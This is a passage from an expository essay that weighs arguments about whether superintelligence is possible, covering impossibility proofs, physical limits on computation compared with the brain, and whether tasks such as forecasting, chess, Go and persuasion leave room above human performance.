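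Penrose has recently put his case in terms of consciousness, saying that AI lacks it and should be called "artificial cleverness" because it mimics what intelligence produces without the insight behind it. Meyer (2026), in *Yes, AI is intelligent. Prove me wrong*, answers that people who say a machine doesn't understand really mean "unlike me, it does not understand". This accuses the critics of vanity but doesn't refute them. The dispute matters little here, because superintelligence is defined by performance, not understanding.

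*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists Gödel's theorem among many proven limits on what programs can prove, decide or learn. Another, the No Free Lunch theorem, implies that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. But this applies to brains as much as to computers, and people can still learn because the problems they meet are far from random. Other entries, such as "uncontainability" and "unpredictability of superhuman AI", concern whether people could confine or predict a very capable system, so they are no reason to worry less about superintelligence.

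### Mathematical models of complex systems

Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that no machine could match or exceed the human mind. They reason that human intelligence belongs to a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that lets it run inside a computer.

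They call a system complex when its parts change, and so does the way those parts affect one another. Energy flows through such a system, it has no clear boundary, and its past alters how it will behave. In a conversation, for example, each speaker reacts to the other's tone, to old memories and to noises in the street, and either can change the subject at any moment, so no equation can predict the next sentence. The solar system, by contrast, has few important parts, the parts stay the same, and the same equations always apply, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead.

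Landgrebe and Smith are right that exact prediction is hopeless, because small errors grow quickly in many systems. If an error doubles every day, then after twenty days an error of one part in a million is as large as the thing being measured.

But a machine doesn't need exact prediction, just as it doesn't need La Forte's perfect simulation. A weather model can produce a year of realistic weather even though it can't predict whether it will rain in London on a given day next year. Landgrebe and Smith must therefore also assume that a computer can equal human intelligence only by running a model of the human mind. But aeroplanes fly without being models of birds, Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess without a model of his brain, and evolution produced the brain without any mathematical model.

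Modern AI systems also don't require anyone to write the equations. Engineers write a rule that adjusts billions of numbers to make the system better at predicting text. Landgrebe and Smith object that such an AI fits only the conditions its training data came from, while a complex system keeps changing. The objection is a valid warning, since systems trained on the past do fail when conditions change, but it is weaker as a proof of impossibility, because people also learn from the past, and engineers can retrain a machine or let it look things up.

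Landgrebe and Smith's 2019 paper, subtitled *Why Turing Machines Cannot Pass the Turing Test*, argued that, for mathematical reasons, no one could program a machine to master human dialogue. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, asked judges to chat for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time and say which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, the judges picked it as the person 73% of the time. Five minutes is a short test and doesn't show general intelligence, but the result counts against the paper's claim about dialogue.

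### Learning human behaviour from data

Van Rooij and colleagues offer the most precise of the arguments. They assume that human thought is a form of computation, so they agree that a program with human abilities exists in principle. But they claim that finding such a program by machine learning would take an astronomical amount of time and data, which makes it a practical impossibility in the terms used here. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades or so will be at best a "decoy" that only looks like a human mind.

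They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has every advantage. Her data are perfect samples of what people do in different situations, with no errors or bias. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented, and a program that does the job is guaranteed to exist. Each sample pairs a situation s with a behaviour b. She has to find a program A, small enough to fit in her computer's memory, that satisfies

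Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and ten of them are human-like, it is 1%. The program has to beat this chance by only a small margin ε(n), and Dr. Ingenia needs only a small probability of finding such a program. Both the margin and the probability must be at least 1/n^d for some fixed power d, so that neither shrinks too fast as situations get longer.

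The proof is by contradiction and uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces pairs, each made of a string of n zeros and ones and a single extra digit. Either a short, fast program predicts the extra digit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The puzzle is to say which, given a promise that one of the two is true. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable.

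Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that always worked. She could feed it pairs from the puzzle as if they were situations and behaviours, test the resulting program on fresh pairs, and repeat this several times. If the best program did clearly better than a coin flip, she could conclude that a perfect program exists, and otherwise that none does. She would have solved an intractable problem quickly, so no such method can exist.

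A problem is intractable if the work needed to solve it grows too fast with the size of the input, n, for any computer to keep up. When n is 100, a computer doing a billion steps a second would finish a method that needs n² steps in a hundred-thousandth of a second. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps would take the same computer about 40 trillion years. Strictly speaking, the result shows only that Dr. Ingenia's problem is "NP-hard". Nearly all computer scientists believe that such problems have no fast solution, though nobody has proved it.

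Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the argument. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem with samples of human behaviour, but their proof allows data from almost any source that a fast program could imitate. The proof therefore shows that no method can learn from *every* such source, which computer scientists have known in outline since the 1980s. A method that learns human behaviour may fail on the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case there is no contradiction.

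Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled pictures. Every step still holds, so the proof would also show that no computer can learn to label those photographs, which computers have been doing since 2012. It would even show that no computer can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Some sources are impossible to learn from in practice. Cryptographers, for example, design functions that scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can work out the rule from examples. Human behaviour is much more orderly. People's sentences mostly follow grammar, and their chess moves follow the rules. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that this behaviour in particular is hard to learn.

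One could defend this claim by pointing out that people with pen and paper can carry out complicated procedures, including encryption. Guerzhoy replies that nobody can predict a message encrypted with a secret key that is missing from the data, so a machine's failure to do so would reveal little about its intelligence. If the data include the intermediate steps, the task may become easy. He adds that a learner can start with helpful assumptions about its subject. The networks that learned ImageNet were built to suit natural images, which made the photographs much easier to learn from. Nobody knows whether equally good assumptions exist for general intelligence, but nobody has ruled them out. Children learn to behave like the people around them within a couple of decades, which is some evidence that such assumptions exist, although children start with a human brain.

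Van Rooij and colleagues expected readers to object that current AI systems already seem human-like. They reply that this impression disappears under rigorous testing, and that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like has not tested it critically enough. Careful tests have exposed many systems that looked better than they were. But if every good result counts as a sign of poor testing, no result could ever count against the theory. They also say that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard of doing better than chance, which is hard to believe. A chatbot usually answers an ordinary question as a person might, while a random string of letters would almost never be such an answer. No single success can refute a theorem about how difficulty grows with n, but this one does count against their claim about existing systems.

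Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable, and he accepts that human behaviour might be intractable to learn. He does not claim that AGI is achievable. Their argument against inevitability therefore still holds, because a program can exist without anyone being able to find it with the computers and data available.

Even a repaired proof would not rule out superintelligence, because it would apply only to machines that behave like people. A superintelligence has to outperform people, and it may do so by behaving differently. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for instance, learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself, without studying human games, and then beat the strongest chess programs of its day.

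## How far the known limits of physics lie above the brain

Physicists know of no law that limits intelligence as such, but several laws limit computers. Any computer, living or built, needs energy, space for its memory and time to send signals between its parts. The limits on these lie far above the brain, though how far depends on which limit one uses and how one measures the brain. Critics therefore can't use them to supply the premise missing from the argument about infinity, that the ceiling on intelligence lies near the human level.

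### Measuring the brain

The human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms and fills about 1.5 litres. It runs on about 20 watts, roughly what a dim light bulb uses. Wang (2026) notes in *How does the brain do more with less energy?* that it is still unclear why the brain works so efficiently. Its fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second.

The brain's computing speed is much harder to estimate. Engineers measure computers in FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, such as 3.7 × 0.25. The brain doesn't work by this kind of arithmetic, so Joseph Carlsmith asked how many FLOP per second a computer would need to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. He wrote his report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation,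 and consulted more than thirty experts.

His main method counts the signals that pass between nerve cells. The brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one cell passes a signal to another, and each carries an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to work out the effect of each signal, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

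Carlsmith compared this with software that does a small part of the brain's work. EfficientNet-B2, a program that labels photographs, roughly matches human accuracy on a standard test and uses 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, which would take the program 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. Carlsmith guessed that this kind of labelling uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity, and that fully matching human vision would take a hundred times more computation than the program uses. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. He called his inputs "very made-up", so the agreement between the two methods is only weak support.

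Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and put the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at under 10%. The range is wide because neuroscientists disagree about which processes matter. Molecules inside nerve cells may do a lot of computing that a count of signals between cells leaves out. On the other hand, single nerve cells are unreliable, and large groups of them seem to carry the same information. A reliable computer would not have to copy that duplication. Carlsmith trained as a philosopher, not a neuroscientist, and he warned that the experts who talked to him may have leaned towards low figures.

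### The energy cost of erasing information

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must release heat when it erases information. For each bit, a single 0 or 1, the least energy it can release is

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. To erase a bit is to set it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. But the basic laws of physics never turn two different situations into exactly the same one, so the difference between the old 0 and the old 1 has to survive somewhere. It ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat.

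At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, the Landauer limit is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. A computer running on the brain's 20 watts could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Cooling the computer would not raise this rate on Earth, because the refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the computer saved.

We can't compare this figure directly with Carlsmith's, because the number of bits erased per FLOP varies. A chip that adds two 8-bit numbers and keeps only the answer erases about 8 bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) allows for some intermediate steps and rounds this up to ten. The multiplier circuits in present chips erase hundreds. Some calculations don't have to erase anything. Factoring 15 into 3 and 5 loses no information, because multiplying them gives 15 again. The same is true of factoring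 a number with hundreds of digits, even though that would take an enormous number of FLOP. We also can't infer how much arithmetic the brain does from its energy use. As Carlsmith points out, a person who multiplies two long numbers mentally sets off a great many nerve signals to do what a computer does in one FLOP.

The comparison does show that the Landauer limit leaves a conventional computer ample room to match the brain. At ten erasures per FLOP, a machine running on 20 watts at the limit could do about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. That is 700,000 times Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ and 7,000 times the top of his main range. With multipliers as wasteful as those in present chips, it could still do about 10¹⁹, a hundred times the top of the range. The limit would stop a 20-watt machine from matching the brain only if that took something like 10²¹ FLOP per second, which Carlsmith thought unlikely.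 A computer can also draw far more than 20 watts.

Even the Landauer limit applies only to computers that erase information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could in principle do any calculation in reversible steps, which keep enough information to run backwards. The computer could then return the energy for each step to the power supply, much as an electric car recovers energy when it brakes. Engineers have built simple circuits that save energy this way, but nobody knows whether a large, fast computer could work like this, and few people have tried. Michael Frank, who works on the problem, put total spending on reversible computing at tens of millions of dollars over several decades, against trillions for ordinary computing, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank January 22 2020* (2020).

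### Speed, memory and distance

Quantum mechanics limits how fast a computer can run on a given amount of energy. When a bit flips from 0 to 1, the object that stores it has to change into a clearly different state, and objects with less energy change more slowly. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that the change takes at least πħ/2E seconds, where E is the object's average energy in joules and ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. A computer with energy E can therefore do at most

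2E/πħ

operations a second. Dividing the work among more parts doesn't raise the total, because each part then has less energy and runs more slowly.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd applied this bound to a one-kilogram, one-litre "ultimate laptop". By Einstein's E = mc², a kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

The Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, limits memory. A ball of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

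2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

bits, where c is the speed of light. For a kilogram in a one-litre ball, that comes to about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd expected much less from his laptop, about 2 × 10³¹ bits, because only a black hole stores as much as the bound allows. A black hole that weighed a kilogram would be so tiny that the bound itself would fall to 4 × 10¹⁶ bits. A more modest goal is one bit per atom, which would give about 10²⁵ bits in a kilogram of ordinary matter. If each of the brain's 10¹⁵ synapses stored as much as a hundred bits, the brain would hold 10¹⁷, a hundred million times fewer.

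Light, the fastest possible signal, travels at about 300,000 kilometres a second, 2.5 million times as fast as the 120 metres a second of signals in the fastest nerve fibres. At that speed, a nerve signal takes just over a thousandth of a second to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light covers about 375 kilometres in the same time, so a computer that wide could send signals between its far ends as quickly as a brain does.

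Light is slow compared with fast electronics, however. It travels only ten centimetres in one cycle of a chip that runs at three billion cycles a second. In Lloyd's laptop, each bit could flip about ten billion times while light crossed the machine. The parts of a large, fast computer must therefore do most of their work without waiting for one another. This suits tasks that can be divided up, but it is a disadvantage when each step depends on the last.

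### Limits that nobody can reach

Lloyd's figure of 5 × 10⁵⁰ is a poor guide to what anyone could build. To use all the energy in its mass, the laptop would have to turn all its matter into energy. Its memory would reach nearly 600 million kelvins and look, in Lloyd's words, "like a thermonuclear explosion". The laptop would also make errors and have to get rid of them as heat. With one error in every ten billion operations, it would give off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun, through a surface the size of a large envelope. Lloyd said at the start that people might never reach these limits, however ingenious they became.

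He also estimated what a kilogram of matter could do without exploding. If every atomic nucleus stored a bit, and the ordinary electrical forces between nuclei and electrons did the switching, each bit could flip about 10¹⁵ times a second, for a total of about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. When he wrote, small quantum computers already stored bits on single nuclei in this way, but only a handful. Controlling 10²⁵ bits would be much harder. Even reading out a memory one hundredth of that size at a trillion bits a second would take thousands of years.

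A machine can do more arithmetic than the brain while staying far below these limits. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023) gives the speed of Frontier, then the fastest supercomputer, as 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which is 17 times the top of Carlsmith's main range for the brain.

| Computer | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Human brain (Carlsmith's main range) | equivalent to 10¹³–10¹⁷ FLOP |
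| Frontier, on 21 million watts | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| Conventional computer at the Landauer limit, on 20 watts | about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter (Lloyd) | about 10⁴⁰ bit operations |
| One kilogram turned entirely into energy (Lloyd) | 5 × 10⁵⁰ bit operations |

A bit operation is much simpler than a FLOP, but this hardly affects the comparison. If a FLOP took ten thousand bit operations, a kilogram of ordinary matter could still do 10³⁶ FLOP per second.

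Frontier uses about a million times as much power as the brain, but newer chips are more efficient. Forethought estimates that by 2025 the best could do about 10¹³ FLOP per joule in the low-precision arithmetic that AI systems use. On Carlsmith's main range, the brain does the equivalent of between 5 × 10¹¹ and 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, so these chips may already be as efficient as the brain or may be hundreds of times less efficient. Forethought also estimates, in what it calls a rough research note, that the Landauer limit allows about three million times the efficiency of these chips. These physical laws don't determine how much of that gap engineers can close or how much it would cost.

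### A computer that becomes a black hole

A computer can't grow forever, because gravity would eventually crush it. In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, the physicist Dan Roberts worked out when this would happen to a pile of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most modern AI. He wrote the essay while at the investment firm Sequoia Capital.

A mass M becomes a black hole if it fits inside a ball of radius

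R = 2GM/c²

where G is the constant in Newton's law of gravity. This radius is proportional to the mass, so eight times as many GPUs make it eight times as large. The pile itself only becomes twice as wide, because eight times the volume means twice the width. However small the black-hole radius is at first, it must eventually catch up with the size of the pile.

Roberts used an Nvidia server that holds eight GPUs, weighs 130 kilograms and takes up 0.15 cubic metres. A ball of N such servers packed together has a radius of about 0.33 × N^(1/3) metres, and its black-hole radius is 1.9 × 10⁻²⁵ × N metres. The two are equal when N is about 2.2 × 10³⁶, or about 1.8 × 10³⁷ GPUs, which agrees with Roberts's round figure of 10³⁷. The ball would weigh 3 × 10³⁸ kilograms, about as much as 150 million Suns. If it were centred where the Sun is, it would reach the asteroid belt.

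The calculation assumes that gravity never crushes the servers. But no known force can hold up a cold ball of matter heavier than about three Suns, so a solid pile would probably collapse at around 4 × 10²⁹ GPUs. A builder could avoid this by spreading the servers out in space, though this would slow communication. Both numbers are far beyond anything people could make. Turning the whole Earth into servers would yield about 4 × 10²³ GPUs, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 on roughly 10⁴.

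These limits are far above the computing power of the brain. One of the GPUs in Roberts's server does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is Carlsmith's figure for a whole brain. Fewer than 10¹⁰ people are alive, so even the smaller limit, equivalent to 4 × 10²⁹ GPUs, is more than 10¹⁹ times the combined computing power of all human brains.

Roberts didn't claim otherwise. He listed some powers people imagine an unlimited computer having, such as solving science or simulating a person so exactly that the person couldn't tell, and asked whether any of them would be possible with 10³⁷ GPUs but impossible with 10³⁶. He saw no clear reason why the bound should stop a machine from doing science, since people do science without any GPUs, and said he didn't know about the simulation. He concluded that physical limits probably matter only to someone who imagines "an infinitely powerful god", not to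 someone who thinks of AI as a technology, even an incredibly transformative one. Roberts hoped that physics would at least remove the most extreme scenarios from the debate. It does remove those that need unlimited computation, but not the danger of a machine that merely far outperforms people.

### Whether the brain is already close to its limits

Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain leaves much less room for improvement than these figures suggest, because it is already highly efficient in energy, space and speed. If it is near the practical limits, he reasons, engineers who build a machine as good as the brain will already have made most of the possible improvements, so a sudden leap far beyond it is less likely. He has used this argument against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone and estimated that the brain is about a million times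 less efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows.

Cannell gives three main reasons why a real computer needs much more energy than the Landauer limit. Reliably erasing a bit takes about fifty times the limit. The brain's signals are analog, meaning their strength matters, so the equivalent of one 8-bit multiplication needs thousands of charge carriers and uses about 6,000 electronvolts (an electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules). Both brains and chips also lose energy whenever they send a signal along a nerve or a wire.

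*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes all three. A computer can in principle recover most of the energy that makes a bit reliable. It can multiply with digital signals, for which the Landauer limit is less than a third of an electronvolt. And moving information doesn't have to use energy, since a hard disk drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using any. The essay's main objection is that Cannell treats engineering difficulties, such as the losses in a wire, as thermodynamic limits.

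Cannell answered that he had always meant conventional computers, the kind people know how to build, and accepted that he should say so. He also agreed that reversible computers could eventually do better, though he doubted that they would soon. His claim is therefore about practical limits in the near future. Even that limit may not matter much, according to one reply to *Brain Efficiency*, because finding algorithms as capable as the brain's may be the harder step, and designers can give a machine more power than a brain gets.

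Physicists who have looked at the brain mostly think it is far from the Landauer limit. Jess Riedel pointed out in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020) that nerves burn far more energy than the limit requires for a signal as simple as a command to kick a leg. David Wolpert noted in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020) how much complicated machinery a nerve cell uses to send a single bit. Some evolved processes come closer to the limit. Carlsmith quotes an estimate that cells assemble proteins for only about ten times the energy that the limit requires, but this is chemistry inside a cell and doesn't show that thinking is equally efficient.

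Even if the brain is as efficient as anything made of living cells can be, that doesn't make it the most capable computer possible. A bicycle uses much less energy per kilometre than a lorry, but a lorry can carry twenty tonnes. Anyone who argues that the brain's efficiency is a barrier to superintelligence has to show that a more capable machine would need more energy than people can supply.

Stiefel and Coggan try to show this with an equation:

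E(superintelligence) = E(brain) × f × G × s

The estimate multiplies the brain's power use, taken as 12 watts, by three factors. These are how many times more energy a computer needs for the same work (f, 2.7 × 10¹³), the number of people the machine has to outthink (G, 8 billion), and how far it must surpass them (s, 3). The result is about 8 × 10²⁴ watts. Outthinking just one person would still take nearly 10¹⁵ watts, some 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

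Nearly all of this comes from f, which Stiefel and Coggan took from a Swiss project that simulates mouse brain tissue in great biological detail. (The running costs they quote for it give a value about four times smaller.) But simulating how an object works inside usually takes far more computation than doing the object's job. Carlsmith mentions a transistor-by-transistor simulation of an old microprocessor that ran about a million times slower than one would expect from the usual speed of programs on the host computer. Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine needn't copy the brain's biology, but they insist it would have to do the same amount of computation as the brain, and they rule out clever shortcuts by assumption.

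With Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and Forethought's 10¹³ FLOP per joule, a computer would need 100 watts to match one brain and 300 to match three. At the top of Carlsmith's range, matching three would take 30,000 watts, still less than many office buildings use. Matching three times the combined brainpower of humanity would take at least 2.4 × 10¹² watts, about twice American generating capacity. So energy could seriously limit a machine that has to outthink everyone at once, but not one that has to outthink any individual. Stiefel and Coggan do not think superintelligence is impossible in principle, and expect that new hardware modelled on biology might avoid the problem.

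### More computation and more intelligence

All these comparisons measure computation, and a computer with far more of it than the brain may still be less intelligent. Frontier exceeded Carlsmith's main range but could not do most of what a person can. Carlsmith stressed that the right software may be very hard to create. The computer would also need enough memory, and connections fast enough to keep its processors busy. Training a system can also take far more computation than using it. One image-recognition network he describes needs 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

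Among animals, too, a larger brain doesn't always mean greater intelligence. Humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees and have brains about three times as large, but elephants are less intelligent than humans even though their brains are about three times the size of ours.

How much extra computation helps depends on the method that uses it. Suppose a computer solves puzzles of size n by trying every possibility, which takes 2ⁿ steps, and can manage sizes up to 100. A computer 10²⁵ times faster, roughly the gap between Carlsmith's figure for the brain and Lloyd's for a kilogram of ordinary matter, could manage only sizes up to 183 in the same time. If someone found a method that took n² steps instead, the same speedup would allow puzzles three trillion times larger.

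## Which tasks leave room for better-than-human performance

Extra computing power doesn't help with a task that people already do as well as anything could. So a critic can accept that physics allows computers far more powerful than the brain and still doubt superintelligence, by arguing that people already do the tasks that matter almost as well as possible. The argument from infinity leaves out this premise, which researchers can test one task at a time.

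### The case for low ceilings

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that machines can far outdo people at only a few real-world tasks. Chess is one, because it rewards fast calculation and people calculate slowly. They argue that most tasks don't need such speed, and that engineers can build narrow automatic tools for those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor. In many other areas they expect a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes nobody can avoid because the events are partly random. For example, someone who knows everything about a fair die will still guess the next roll correctly only one time in six.

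Narayanan and Kapoor think people are close to the limit of possible performance in forecasting and persuasion. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if they work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. Evidence could prove either prediction wrong, which makes them more useful than a general claim that the human mind is special.

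Narayanan and Kapoor also say there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than "people acting with the help of AI". This standard makes superintelligence almost impossible by definition, because a person who copies the machine's suggestions will do as well as the machine. They admit that in chess the human partner can hardly do better than defer to the program. Unless the person contributes something, then, a tie between an AI and a person using it is not evidence that the task leaves little room for better-than-human performance.

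Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, treats the room for better-than-human performance as an open question in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She thinks there is little room where people already get most of the possible value. She suggests that a fork may be 95% as good as a fork can be, so a brilliant designer could hardly improve it. She expects more room where thinking time limits performance, or where people use clumsy methods, as they do when multiplying long numbers in their heads.

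Contests such as trials are harder to classify. A better lawyer can beat a worse one, but if both sides use equally brilliant machines, trials may come out much as before. Machines could then be far better lawyers than people without getting more from a trial than people did. Grace guesses that there is a lot of room for better-than-human performance overall, though she doesn't think this is obvious.

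### The argument that general ability can't come free

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, that a superintelligence can be defined but not built. He starts from the No Free Lunch theorem, under which a method that does better than average on some problems must do worse on others.

For example, suppose a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of zeros and ones and has to guess the last. There are eight possible strings. The rule "repeat the second digit" is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, and the opposite rule is right for the other four. Every rule gets four out of eight right, so no rule is better than any other.

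But this is true only if all eight strings are equally likely. If the strings record whether it rained on three successive days, and wet days tend to follow wet days, the first rule does better. Hoel accepts that the theorem counts every possible problem, however unlikely, so he relies on a broader principle, which he supports with an analogy from evolution. No organism could be the fittest in every environment, since it would have to survive more heat than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, multiply faster than other bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Similarly, he argues, no single brain or network could play perfect Go, bluff at poker, tell a funny story and factor huge numbers. Improving it for one task would handicap it for another, and specialists would outcompete it.

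Trade-offs of this kind limit only a system that is already as good as its resources allow. A mechanic can improve both the speed and the fuel economy of a badly tuned car, but once the car is perfectly tuned, improving one means giving up some of the other. One of Hoel's readers pointed out that people are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, and that people too may be far from the point where getting better at one task means getting worse at another. The reader added that software, unlike an animal's body, can rearrange itself for each task. A superintelligence also has to beat only people, not every specialist machine, and people are very bad at some tasks, such as factoring huge numbers.

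Hoel first published the essay in 2017, when most AI systems did only one thing. He cited work by Julian Togelius in which no game-playing program did well across a wide range of computer games. He has since added that single systems now do very well at many tasks, and that he expects AI as general as a person in his lifetime. He still thinks true superintelligence is impossible. That position has become harder to defend, because the trade-offs would have to allow machines as general as people but start to limit them just above the human level.

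### What chaos, hard problems and missing causes rule out

Some ceilings are real and well understood. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in the first measurement is δ₀, the error after time t is roughly

δ(t) = δ₀ × e^(λt)

where λ measures how fast errors grow. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ, which happens at time

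T = ln(Δ/δ₀)/λ

Because this is a logarithm, making the first measurement ten times more accurate adds the same amount of time, ln(10)/λ, however good the instruments already are.

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days, so that λ is about 0.35 per day. A forecaster who starts with temperatures accurate to 0.1 degrees will be off by 10 degrees after about 13 days. With instruments ten times better, this takes 20 days, and with instruments a million times better, it takes 53. But in the real atmosphere, the smallest errors grow fastest, so each improvement gains less time than the one before. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead. Grace therefore doubts that AI could predict the weather much further ahead than people do.

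This ceiling is close to what people achieve with satellites and supercomputers, but far above what anyone could manage by looking at the sky. So it doesn't show that the unaided mind is near the limit.

Other problems are hard because the best answer takes too long to find. A driver who starts in one of 20 towns, visits the other 19 and returns home has about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes. With 60 towns there are about 7 × 10⁷⁹, close to the number of atoms in the observable universe. Finding the shortest route is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works on every map. But programs have found the shortest route, and proved it shortest, on particular maps with tens of thousands of points. A method from the 1970s also quickly finds a route that is never more than 50% longer than the shortest. Computational hardness therefore doesn't prevent a machine from planning better routes than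 any human dispatcher, even if the machine can't find the shortest route on every map.

A third limit is that data may not reveal what causes what. Suppose an economist wants to know whether electing the opposition harms the economy, but has records only of who won each election and how the economy did the year after. Suppose also that half of all elections take place in a bad economy, and that whoever wins, a bad economy is still bad a year later 70% of the time, while a good one turns bad 20% of the time. The opposition wins 80% of elections held in a bad economy and 40% of those held in a good one. In the records, a bad economy will follow 53% of opposition victories and only 33% of defeats, even though the election results had no effect on the economy.

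No one, however intelligent, could find the truth from those records alone, because the same numbers would appear if opposition governments really did damage the economy. The economist needs either more information, such as the state of the economy before each election, or an experiment. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives a similar example, and suggests that AI might do better than people by keeping track of many more variables. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to consider but not for a computer. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing whether AI can predict causes in Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can't rerun an election, but they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

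These limits rule out a machine that always predicts the future correctly. But a superintelligence doesn't need perfect prediction, just as it doesn't need La Forte's perfect simulation, and even a small advantage over people can produce large gains. Suppose a gambler can pick the winner of an even-money bet 55% of the time and stakes a tenth of her money each time. If she wins exactly 550 of a thousand bets, she ends up with about 150 times as much money as she started with, despite being wrong 450 times.

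Many goals also need little prediction. A sailor who can't forecast the next gust can still reach the harbour by adjusting the sail when it comes. A machine that notices more and reacts faster can handle events better than a person, even when neither could have predicted them.

### Chess and Go

Deep Blue beat Kasparov only narrowly in 1997, by 3½ points to 2½, but chess programs have since greatly extended their lead over people. Scott Alexander measures that lead by handicap in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. When programs first beat the best players, giving the person an extra pawn was enough to reverse the result. The handicap needed is now about 2.4 pawns. He estimates that a three-pawn handicap is worth about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. The best human play is therefore at least about 2.4 pawns short of perfect,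 and possibly more, since he sees no clear sign that the programs have stopped improving.

Computers have worked out perfect play for chess positions with seven or fewer pieces. Some of these positions take more than 500 moves to win against the best defence, and no grandmaster could find such a win unaided.

In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, by four games to one. A later version, which learned only by playing against itself, won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee. More than two thousand years of study and fierce competition had therefore not brought people close to the best possible play.

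However, a system can be far better than the best people on average and still lose to an amateur who knows its weakness. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program with a trick that another computer program had found. The Go program was far better than any champion in normal play but did not detect that its opponent was slowly surrounding its stones.

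Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines are far better than people at board games, but say most tasks are not like chess. Persuasion and forecasting are better tests of that claim than board games are.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute or the University of Oxford. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person without being told which, and then rated it again. The discussions typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

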